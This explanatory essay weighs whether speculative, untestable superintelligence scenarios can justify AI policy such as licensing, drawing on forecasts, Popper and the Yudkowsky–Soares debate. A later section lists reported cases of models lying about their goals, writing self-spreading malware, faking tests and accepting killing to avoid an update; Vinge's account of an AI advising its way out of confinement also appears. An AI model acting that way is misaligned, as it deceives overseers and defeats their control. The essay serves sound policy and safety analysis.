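# When a Speculative or Untestable Scenario Can Justify Present Policy

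## The argument, the reply and the terms they use

Governments sometimes have to decide whether to restrict a technology because of an outcome that has never occurred and that nobody can picture in any detail. For example, an official may receive a proposal to require companies to get a licence before they build or distribute powerful AI models, because some later model could become a superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work) and escape human control. If the official asks what that event would look like and how anyone could check the claim, the licence's supporters can offer theory, analogy and expert judgement, but no past case or trial. A speculative outcome is one that has no close precedent and whose likelihood is estimated mainly from theory or judgement. By contrast, it is easy to picture the licence and the small firms that would fail to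 get one.

Two forecasts from April 2025 show the disagreement about AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI systems speed up AI research until, during 2027, they surpass all humans at all tasks. It has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race on. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They call their task impossible but still worth attempting.

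In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, and they think people can keep control of the technology without drastic policy. They consider superintelligence, as its proponents usually conceive it, incoherent.

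### The sceptical argument

The case against acting on a speculative outcome has three premises:

1. Nobody can describe the outcome.
2. A government has good reason for a policy only if someone can say how the policy changes the outcome's likelihood or severity.
3. Nobody can say this about an outcome that nobody can describe.

The outcome therefore gives no basis for policy. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

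Narayanan and Kapoor come close to asserting that nobody can describe the outcome. They write that people at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later in 2025, they say that nobody can meaningfully anticipate or prepare for whatever follows the world they forecast. The analogy with the Industrial Revolution supports the sceptic less than it seems to, because it does not show that superintelligence is as far from present AI as the computer was from the spinning jenny. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that distance from their forecast of slow change, which *AI 2027* disputes.

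Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) reach a similar premise in *Dark Speculation* without relying on slow change. They observe that when a regulator assesses a new drug, everyone already knows what liver damage is and how serious it is, and the open question is how often the drug causes it at a given dose. For the most advanced AI, analysts cannot complete the list of things that might go wrong. To lengthen that list, the paper proposes that one team write detailed stories of catastrophe, that insurance underwriters estimate the probability and losses for each, and that the two groups repeat the exercise.

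The model for this comes from the United States, where a federal terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads 15,000 curies of caesium-137 from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a named day. No such attack has happened anywhere, so an event can be described in detail even if it has no precedent. But the Atlanta exercise is built from things that physicists and insurers know well, such as TNT, caesium-137 and wind, and a story about superintelligence has fewer such elements. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot remove the ambiguity.

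The demand that someone state a policy's effect is appealing because a restriction can itself do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think licences and bans on freely downloadable models might help to contain a superintelligence, but would concentrate the market and aggravate other dangers if AI turns out to be a normal technology. An official who cannot say how a licence would affect the feared outcome can judge it only by its harms. A year later, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan ask for stronger justification when a restriction addresses an anticipated harm instead of a demonstrated one, when it burdens people who do not cause the harm, or when it bypasses normal lawmaking. They do not rule out precaution. A licensing law passed by a legislature in the ordinary way would meet their objection about lawmaking,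 but it would still burden companies for harms that nobody has yet seen.

The argument that we cannot know a policy's effect on an outcome we cannot describe is weaker than it looks, because some policies depend less on the details than others. The architect of a theatre does not know which fault will start a fire, or in which row, but can still say that wider exits will save lives, because people have to get out in every theatre fire. The sceptic can fairly ask what all the routes to superintelligence have in common, and whether the licence acts on it.

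The argument applies only to outcomes of this kind. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work, observes that Narayanan and Kapoor's case does not extend to laws on harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and job losses from current or near-future generative AI.

### The reply

The reply starts from the policy and leaves the dispute over superintelligence unresolved. People who disagree about superintelligence may still support the same policy for different reasons. Take a rule that obliges developers to report serious incidents. Someone who fears superintelligence wants the reports as an early warning, and someone who expects ordinary technology wants them because they show where products fail. A policy that people with rival scenarios each judge worthwhile is a shared measure. Narayanan and Kapoor list incident reporting, early warning systems and whistleblower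 protection among what they call "no regret" policies. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a later joint statement with three of the *AI 2027* forecasters, backs transparency, auditing and technical expertise in government.

This defeats the argument as stated above. Incident reporting can be worthwhile even if superintelligence never arrives, so a government can have good reason for a policy that does not change the speculative outcome. The sceptic can repair the argument with a narrower premise, that the outcome *itself* counts as a reason for a policy only if someone can say how the policy changes it. The repaired argument survives the reply but rules out far less. It does not count against any shared measure and applies only to costly measures, meaning policies that are justified only if the speculative outcome is likely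 or grave enough. The licence the official is considering is probably a costly measure.

A single undecided government can reason in a similar way without waiting for rival camps to agree. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommends "optionality", which means keeping the ability to respond well across a broad range of scenarios. It explicitly assumes, among other things, that there is a real possibility of AI within ten years that brings a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to manage them. Someone who gives the ten-year possibility no weight has no reason to follow the argument further, so this version of the reply still needs a judgement about the outcome, though a rough one is enough.

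### Four complaints behind the word "speculative"

A critic who dismisses a scenario as speculative may mean that it is indescribable, untestable, improbable or of unknown probability. People often treat these complaints as the same, but they need different answers.

An outcome is indescribable if nobody can say what it would consist of. For example, a couple planning a kitchen to last forty years cannot leave a gap for the appliance everyone will want by then, because they do not know its size or what it does.

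A man wears his grandfather's watch to every job interview and believes his luck would be worse without it. He credits the watch if he gets the job, and if he doesn't, he says it spared him something worse. His belief is untestable because nothing that happens to him can count against it.

A lottery win is only improbable, because the ticket holder can imagine it, check the result and calculate the exact odds. When two guests meet at a dinner party, their host can easily imagine them married and can eventually find out whether they marry, but can't give a probability that others would have to accept. The probability of their marriage is therefore unknown, and it may be high.

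The complaints can also contradict each other. A critic who calls superintelligence wildly improbable claims to know enough about it to estimate a probability, so they can't easily add that nobody can say what it is. A low probability also doesn't settle what to do. In early 2025 astronomers estimated that the asteroid YR4 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to explain their own, rather different, definition of "speculative". They call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and research could find out whether it is. The asteroid was a speculative risk by this definition, but nuclear war is not. They also consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that an advanced AI does disastrous harm by acting against its developer's or user's intent. Under their definition,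 the fact that a risk is speculative is a reason to investigate it.

### Popper's criterion

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957) gave the complaint about testability its standard form in *Science*, a lecture on his own work. A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. Einstein's theory of gravitation is falsifiable because it implies that the sun bends starlight, so stars near the sun should appear to have moved slightly away from it. Astronomers can photograph those stars only during an eclipse, and they compare the picture with one of the same stars taken at night. If Arthur Eddington's expedition of 1919 had found no shift, the theory would have failed.

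Alfred Adler's psychology, which traces behaviour to feelings of inferiority, fails Popper's test. Popper imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life to save the child. Adler's theory accounts for both with equal ease. The first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that the theory excluded, and he came to see this as a weakness, although the theory's admirers considered it a strength.

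Popper offered the criterion to separate science from pseudo-science. He said he was not asking when a theory is true or acceptable, and he thought much of what Freud and Adler said was quite important and might one day become part of a testable psychology. He treated what governments may do as a separate subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he turned to political philosophy after the annexation of Austria in 1938 and published his critique of totalitarianism, *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, in 1945.

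Philosophers also dispute whether falsifiability can separate science from non-science. John Norton, in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, notes that atomic theories were plausible speculation without significant evidence until the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. A minister in 1750 who dismissed atoms for that reason would have been wrong, but spending nothing on them was not clearly a mistake.

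Calling a scenario unfalsifiable does not settle whether a policy based on it is justified. It does point to a practical difficulty, because if no observation could count against the scenario, the government could not use observations to decide when to lift the restriction. Some critics say that predictions of AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable, which has to be checked against what each prediction claims.

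### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In the strict sense, people face risk when they can list the possible events and estimate the probability of each, though in everyday speech "risk" and "uncertainty" are near synonyms. Narayanan and Kapoor name two sound ways to estimate the probabilities: from a record of similar events, as car insurers do, or from an exact model, as in poker. A concrete risk is a harm that has already occurred or whose mechanism people have observed, so they can estimate its frequency or size. For example, a sepsis prediction tool sold by the company Epic missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

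According to Carpenter and colleagues' summary of his 1921 account, the economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for situations in which people can list the events but cannot assign probabilities to them, as in the small example of the dinner guests. Following John Kay and Mervyn King, the same paper uses "radical uncertainty" for situations in which people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events.

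Deep uncertainty exists when the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. Unlike Knight's uncertainty, which one person can face alone, it arises from disagreement between people, and it can exist even when each of them feels sure. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, applies the term to AI because experts disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, what form it will take, what risks it will bring and which measures would suit it. The two forecasts of April 2025 fit this definition. They differ on more than the probability of superintelligence, since Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the usual concept makes sense at all. The official has to choose a policy for a public that includes both camps.

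### The questions an assessor must answer

An official or analyst who has to judge a speculative scenario can work through these questions in order:

1. How much of the outcome can anyone describe, and is that enough to say what a policy would do to it?
2. Which observations does the scenario rule out, and could anyone make them before the outcome arrives?
3. Is there a defensible probability, or only a range, or neither?
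4. Which measures would holders of rival forecasts each judge worthwhile?
5. Where that agreement runs out, how likely or how grave must the outcome be before a costly measure is worth its price?
6. Should the government act now or wait for evidence, and which observable sign, named in advance, should bring a prepared measure into force?
7. How much money and attention should the scenario get when concrete risks compete for both?

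## Checking how much of the outcome can be described

The sceptic's first premise is that nobody can describe the outcome. This could mean that nobody can describe all of it, which is also true of next year's harvest, or that nobody can describe any part of it that matters for policy. Only the second reading supports the third premise, that nobody can say how a policy would change the outcome. An official considering the licence therefore needs to know which parts of the superintelligence scenario cannot be described, and whether the case for the licence depends on them.

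### The case that superintelligence is beyond description

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence with the rise of humankind. Other animals adapt to new problems at about the speed of natural selection, but people can test plans in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines more intelligent than humans to open another gap as large. He called their arrival the Singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

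Vinge had met this difficulty when he tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI reference site Arbital, quotes his account, in which the editor John Campbell rejected the story with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge thought that speeding up a human mind would not produce the strangest kind of superintelligence. A dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years would probably still not reach a human insight, and a faster human mind may likewise be unable to reach the insights of a better kind of mind.

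Even so, Vinge describes a good deal. He names four routes to superhuman intelligence: single computers, large networks, people closely joined to computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He expects laws against the technology to fail, because anyone who obeys them would fall behind someone who does not. He thinks confinement would fail too, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it could eventually give them advice that happened to set it free. He considers human extinction possible, and he says people can still set the initial conditions, though they may not know which ones to choose. He mainly finds the world after the Singularity hard to picture.

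Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's claim on an email list, where Vinge restated it. He said superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, which is much weaker than saying that nobody can know anything about them. The economist Robin Hanson complained that this seemed to mean only that big changes would come. This matters for policy because an official who is told only to expect big changes cannot work out how a licence would affect them.

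Hal Finney discussed the comparison between people facing a superintelligence and insects facing people. A butterfly understands nothing about humans, but it avoids large animals, which protects it from people who want to catch it. Finney concluded that we might also be able to predict some simple things about a superintelligence. However, avoiding large animals does not help the butterfly when a farmer ploughs up the meadow, so we can make a few correct predictions and still fail to predict what matters.

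Part of the outcome can also be described in Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with the Industrial Revolution, since they accept that people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world. A town clerk near the first cotton mills could see that the mills drew families from the countryside, and he could plan the houses, water and drains they would need without foreseeing computers.

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the first author of *AI 2027*, published the essay *What 2026 looks like*. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say that his predictions about its social effects did not, overall, even get the direction right. Kokotajlo has conceded the point. One forecaster's record over a few years is thin evidence, but it suggests that an official should trust a description of what AI will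 be able to do more than one of how society will respond.

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He writes that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring, and that the same was true of fire and fossil fuels. The printing press helped bring about the scientific revolution and also brought the writings of Lenin and Hitler, yet Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would choose to have it. He adds that destruction is easier to imagine than how a society holds together, so people who reason about AI for long enough talk themselves into pessimism.

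These comparisons come from a history that humanity survived, and we can judge printing because we know how it turned out. An adviser in 1450 who followed Cowen's rule could not have said whether the press would do more good than harm.

### The prediction problem

In an entry for Open Philanthropy's essay contest on AI, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the difficulty comes from intelligence itself. Calling an AI system safe requires predicting whether its actions will lead to acceptable outcomes. They call this the prediction problem and suspect it has no solution.

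Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with an earlier result by Alfonseca and colleagues, which rests on the halting problem. No single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof uses a hypothetical AI that runs whatever program it receives and starts hurting people if that program stops. A procedure that could judge the safety of every AI would have to judge this one, which would solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this result too general to show that safe AI is impossible. By the same reasoning, no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator, yet engineers still build reliable calculators.

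Their own argument concerns a single, highly intelligent system:

1. No intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons.
2. If a fairly simple method could predict with certainty whether the system's decisions would be safe, the system could run that method on itself and know the result in advance.
3. Therefore no such method exists.

They defend the first premise as intuitively plausible but do not claim to have proved it. They also concede that people can often predict their own decisions with high probability. For example, someone can be fairly sure, without thinking about it, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. The argument therefore rules out proof that a highly intelligent system is safe, but leaves open whether someone could show that it is probably safe. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that when human survival is at stake, a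 probable answer needs a provable margin of error, and nobody knows how to supply one. An official can accept this standard of safety without believing that the system is beyond description.

They support strong political measures against further increases in AI capabilities because they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to use such a system, whereas Cowen concludes that society should "take the plunge". The two sides disagree about who bears the burden of proof, and an official who accepts that nobody can foresee the results of superintelligence still has to decide that question.

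### Foreseeing the result without the moves

If you could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. A novice therefore cannot predict which moves a much stronger player will make, but can still predict that the stronger player will win.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about superintelligence, gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you do not know. You cannot predict whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction, but you can be confident that it will reach the airport if you know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get you there.

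Arbital uses a second player, RandomBlue, to show that this confidence about the result reflects knowledge rather than ignorance. Before each move, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. You then have the same expectations about either player's next move, but very different expectations about who will win. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you fear that it has seen something you missed, whereas if RandomBlue makes the same move, you expect to beat it sooner. The difference comes from your belief that Deep Blue is trying to win and is good at it, which a list of move probabilities doesn't include.

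This kind of prediction fails if either the goal or the advantage is unknown. We know Kasparov's advantage from his record, as a reader points out in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, but no superintelligence has a record against human institutions. The advantage may also be confined to one setting. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice who cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board still knows that it will not knock the board over. Our reason for expecting to lose at chess is a reason to fear a superintelligence only if we think it would have the advantage in the world at large.

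The goal is harder to establish. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that nobody needs to predict each move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, to know that it is trying to win. But developers do not write a goal into the most capable AI systems the way chess programmers did. They train the system and hope that it learns the intended goal. A robot trained to find a red square in a maze may have learned to solve mazes or to seek out red, and its success in the maze fits both explanations. If it learned to seek out red, it might start painting the ground once it had red paint.

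One reply is that we may not need to know the final goal. Arbital argues that if we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals may require the same means, such as energy. If it holds for superintelligence, we could foresee a conflict over resources without knowing the system's final goal. But this prediction relies on a theory about nearly all goals, and that theory needs its own evidence.

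The chess example therefore supports the prediction that if an AI had aims that conflicted with ours and a large advantage over us in the world at large, we would probably lose, however little we knew about its methods. The example cannot settle whether such an AI is coming, which *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about.

### Whether uncertainty is a reason for calm

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander, a blogger and one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, accuses Cowen of inferring "it will be fine" from "we have no idea how this will go". Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. We would have no idea what was going to happen, and this would not reassure us.

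Alexander says he cannot tell what the strong version of Cowen's argument is, so he considers three possibilities. The first is that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so the chance that any particular thing will do so is very low until someone produces strong evidence. Alexander replies that the rate depends on which past cases are used for comparison. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none of them killed everyone. But he also counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species replaced an earlier human ancestor, and says the ancestor died out each time.

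The second version treats extinction as one possibility among a hundred and gives it a 1% chance. This fails in the starship example because anyone could lower the estimated chance of disaster by inventing more kinds of peaceful aliens, such as scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium. The third version assumes there is no danger until someone proves there is. Alexander compares this with early in the Covid pandemic, when, by his account, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, though nobody had yet studied the question.

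Alexander's criticism fits one passage of Cowen's essay well. Cowen calls existential risk from AI a distant possibility "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", and says no one should be much impressed that it is on a par with the others. Here he treats a long list of possible futures as a reason to worry less about one of them.

But Cowen's main argument compares the options, and Alexander's quotations leave most of it out. Cowen thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so society will face radical uncertainty whether or not it builds AI. He argues that AI at least offers large benefits and might help with other existential risks, and that if Americans wait, China may lead instead. He does not infer from AI's unpredictability that it will be fine. He supports work on alignment, meaning the effort to make AI do what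 its developers or users intend, and has funded some of it.

The comparison has a different weakness, which is that Cowen makes predictions of his own. He predicts that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, that AI could prolong American dominance and that international cooperation is not a real option. Someone this confident cannot easily dismiss a forecast of disaster by saying that nobody can foresee the future. And even if things cannot stay as they are, a government can still choose whether to require a licence for building AI.

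### The test of opposite possibilities

Because destruction is easy to imagine, as Cowen observes, an assessor has reason to look deliberately for stories that point the other way. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a method for this in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, which deals mainly with nanotechnology and examines arguments that rest on the mere possibility of a good or bad development. He searches for possibility arguments that point in different directions, uses science to refute some of them or make them more specific, and then checks whether the rest balance each other. If the same disaster could just as well follow from the opposite choice, and neither story has better support, the mere possibility of that disaster is not a reason to prefer either choice.

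We can try this on the licence. Its supporters say that without one, a careless company might build a superintelligence that escapes. An opponent says the licence might drive out all but two companies, and both might make the same mistake, with no independent developer left to notice it before a superintelligence escaped. Both scenarios are possible and neither has happened, so possibility alone is as good a reason to reject the licence as to adopt it.

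The official now has to examine the steps in each story separately. The supporters' story depends on companies skipping a safety test that would have revealed the danger, so the official can ask whether companies under commercial pressure skip such tests and whether the tests find what they are meant to find. The opponent's story depends on the licence reducing the number of developers. If only a handful of companies can afford to train such models anyway, and the licence adds little to their costs, the first step of that story fails and the case for the licence gets stronger. If the tests miss most of the faults that engineers plant to check them, the supporters' story gives much less reason for a licence built around those tests.

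The test works only when the two stories have equal support. The possibility that a smoke alarm might startle someone on the stairs into a fatal fall does not cancel the case for smoke alarms, because we have long experience of fires that killed people in their sleep. The test also applies to hoped-for outcomes. If an opponent of the licence says it might delay an AI that would have prevented a pandemic, a supporter can reply that it might delay an AI that would have helped someone start one.

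### A path that the policy can interrupt

The sceptic's third premise is true if "describe" covers the steps that lead to the outcome as well as the outcome itself, but not if it covers only the outcome, because a policy can work by interrupting one of the steps. For example, a farmer can keep his cows off the railway by shutting a gate, without knowing which train would have hit them.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) tried to find out how much policy follows from a very sparse description of superintelligence. They assume, without trying to prove it, that superintelligence might arrive this century. In their scenario, cheap machines could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and might quickly build better versions of themselves and greatly speed up economic growth. They say almost nothing else about the machines.

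They also avoid choosing a political philosophy. They ask how the special circumstances of superintelligence should shift a person's existing priorities, whatever they are, and call this a "vector field" approach. If X is the weight someone currently gives to economic equality and Y is the special circumstances, the new weight is f<sub>Y</sub>(X). In the simplest case, the function adds the same amount for everyone. The method is useful only if people with different values should shift in similar ways, because otherwise f is a table with a separate entry for each ideology.

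Several of their arguments need only the sparse description, without any account of how the machines think. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of creating a superintelligence, so anyone who cares about fairness has a reason to want her to share the benefits. They also consider a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for every person on Earth. Paying for this with 5% of world output would require a world economy 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. In a world that rich, even someone who cared only slightly about poverty would have a reason to support the payment.

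But these two arguments concern how to share the gains, not how to prevent a disaster. The paper's description of a race is more useful for that. Developers who compete to reach superintelligence first may spend less on safety research and refuse to wait while someone tests their control methods. A government might prevent this with a licence that requires every developer to complete the same tests, which would reduce the advantage of skipping them. Vinge's objection applies here too, because if one country imposes the tests, developers elsewhere may reach superintelligence first. The two sides can then argue about which developers the licence would cover without being able to picture a superintelligence.

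Bostrom and colleagues say that concrete policy options need further work, and some of their aims conflict. They want rapid progress so that people alive today can benefit, and they want developers to take care, but requiring a licence might encourage care while slowing progress. They also want drastic measures, perhaps including intensive global surveillance, to be available in case a failure of international cooperation would otherwise be catastrophic. Their description is too sparse for an official to judge when those measures are needed.

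Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum provide a sharper test of the third premise, because they propose ways to prevent a superintelligence even though they doubt that anyone can predict how one would behave. They point out that some laboratories already screen orders for synthetic DNA to catch dangerous requests, and they imagine companies that sell computing power screening for dangerous AI projects in a similar way. This screening would take place before the unpredictable system existed. But officials would have to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that there is a straightforward way to do this.

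In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should concentrate on deployment, because a long causal chain lies between an advance in AI's capabilities and its effects on society, and benefits and harms appear when people deploy a system. If a dangerous system could escape during development, a rule about deployment would come too late. The licence in our example would apply before anyone builds or distributes a model, so it depends on the claim that a system can be dangerous during development, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

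### What must be describable

Before an official can count a speculative outcome as a reason for a particular measure, someone has to be able to describe:

- **The harm.** The description must be specific enough to show why the outcome would be bad. "Humans permanently lose control of their governments" is enough, but "everything changes" is not.
- **The path.** There must be a stated sequence of steps from present conditions to the harm, and each step needs some support beyond the fact that it is possible.
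- **The step that the measure interrupts.** The official needs to know who acts at this step, how the measure would change what they do, and whether the path could easily go around it.
- **The object of the rule.** Inspectors must be able to recognise the projects or systems that the measure covers.
- **The goal and the advantage.** This applies only if the argument predicts a result without predicting the moves, as in chess.
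- **The opposite story.** The official needs the best account of how the measure could itself cause the harm, and a reason to think that this account has weaker support.

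## Asking what the scenario rules out

When a scenario states its path, each step is a claim that may be false. The official considering the licence needs to know whether anyone could discover that a step is false before a superintelligence arrives.

Suppose a neighbour warns a couple that their clifftop house will fall into the sea. The couple can't test the whole warning until the house falls, but they can test parts of it. If the cliff is crumbling, its edge should get closer to the garden fence, so if the distance hasn't changed after ten winters, that counts against the warning. If the neighbour says instead that the cliff will look sound until it collapses in a single storm, the couple can learn very little from ten quiet winters, and they would do better to ask a geologist about the rock.

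An official can take a scenario apart in the same way:

1. List the claims that must all be true for the scenario to happen.
2. For each claim, name an observation that it forbids, or at least makes unlikely, and that a rival claim would lead people to expect.
3. Ask whether anyone could make that observation before the outcome arrives.

Step 2 mentions a rival because an observation that both sides expect cannot favour either, even if one side predicted it years ago.

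### Four claims in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI built with anything like present methods will have strange goals that nobody intended. They expect that once such an AI is more powerful than humanity, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals. The argument depends on at least four claims.

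| Claim | What would count against it | Can anyone observe this in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Present training methods do not reliably produce the motives that developers intend. | More and more capable systems behave as intended, even in strange and high-pressure situations. | Yes |
| A powerful AI with unintended motives would bring about a world without people. | Such an AI could seize power and leaves people unharmed. | Only in simulations, which the AI may recognise |
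| AI will become powerful enough to defeat humanity. | Progress stalls far below that level. | Yes, though a stall may be temporary |
| Corrections that work on weak systems will fail on a system that could win. | The same corrections keep working as systems get stronger. | Only up to the point where a system could win |

Nobody can safely observe what a hostile AI does once it is able to defeat humans, so people can only study weaker systems beforehand. Much of the dispute is about what they can learn from those systems about a stronger one.

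### The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares avoid any test of their book's claims. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. But they argue that the book's central claim is about the results of existing training methods, which people can already examine, and that the chapter defending it relies on a dialogue between two fictional aliens and stories about an imaginary AI company. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what future superintelligent AI will do and nothing about earlier systems.

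Yudkowsky and Soares offer more evidence online. In a supplement to the book, *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they list six cases:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4, a model made by the company Anthropic, lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write malware that spreads itself.
- In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models from several companies showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update.
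- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks by faking the tests.
- Grok, a model made by xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users towards delusion, psychosis and suicide.

The cases are deliberately unusual. This is sound reasoning, because ordinary cases can't distinguish an AI that deeply wants to help from one with odd drives that usually coincide with helpfulness. Both would be helpful on an ordinary day, just as an honest cashier and a dishonest one would probably both behave well with the shop owner standing next to the till.

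Barnett and colleagues reply that all six behaviours are distinctly human, since Hitler was a person and people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. They conclude that the cases fit a theory of "human drives" better than the book's theory of alien drives. They add that the behaviours are rare, just as wild antisemitism is rare among people.

The six cases do not settle whether the drives are human or alien. Developers train these models on human writing, so a model might pursue an alien goal through blackmail that it could have learned from people. The cases do count against the claim that it is easy to make AI reliably nice, the rival view Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind. The chatbots that fed users' delusions are especially hard to reconcile with that claim, because the same chatbots readily state, when asked, that feeding delusions is harmful.

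Behaviour that no person would show could better distinguish the two theories. Yudkowsky and Soares mention pairs of models whose conversations turn into strange gibberish, and a version of Claude that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. S.K.'s point-by-point reply on the forum LessWrong, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, adds GPT-4o's obsession with spirals. These examples make the drives look less human, but they don't show that the drives are dangerous, because a powerful AI obsessed with spirals might still leave room for people.

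### Replies from the book's defenders

Some defenders say that the drives need not be alien. S.K. argues that if AI had human drives, making it safe could be as hard as it would have been to stop Germans from embracing Nazism. A reader commenting under a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay similarly says that a single superintelligent human would also be very dangerous, probably because of selfish preferences. This is a reasonable defence of the danger, but it gives up part of the book's theory, and another reader answers that without alien preferences the argument is no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's. An official can accept the new argument, but should then ask what it rules out, because evidence of alien behaviour no longer supports it.

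A second reply concerns plots that nobody has seen. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. They add that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might have poisoned them, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. S.K. answers that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model would gain nothing by trying.

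S.K.'s answer explains why the absence of plots is weak evidence of safety, but it makes the theory harder to test, because defenders can give the same answer about every later model until one of them could win. To avoid this, a defender would have to predict what weaker models do when they believe they have a chance of success. The cookie comparison is also incomplete. We trust coworkers partly because we have long experience of how people behave when they have the power to hurt each other, and we have no such experience of AI.

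Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against confidently applying lessons from present AI to a superintelligence. They say an AI might modify itself, or a new kind of algorithm might replace the present ones, and what people had learned would then be out of date. But if this makes a helpful chatbot weak evidence about a superintelligence, it also makes a chatbot that blackmails someone weak evidence.

Both sides also rely on an analogy, and their disagreement can be tested on today's models. The book compares training with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced a species that invented birth control. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can change only the genome, whereas training adjusts every connection in an artificial neural network. They think training is more like a child's upbringing. You can reliably predict that someone raised in a culture that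 universally condemns lending at interest will condemn it too. One reader replies that developers adjust those connections through a scoring rule simple enough to fit easily into DNA, so their control is much cruder than it sounds. If the upbringing analogy is right, someone who knows the training data should be able to predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

A model with alien motives may not cause disaster. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written when its author was about to join Anthropic, argues that such a model might be reliable enough to use in the real world, including in situations unlike its training. But the paper calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on this once AI is smarter than humans.

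### A test also depends on other assumptions

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation. A physicist who derives a prediction from a theory also assumes that the instruments work and that nothing else is interfering. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the experiment does not show which.

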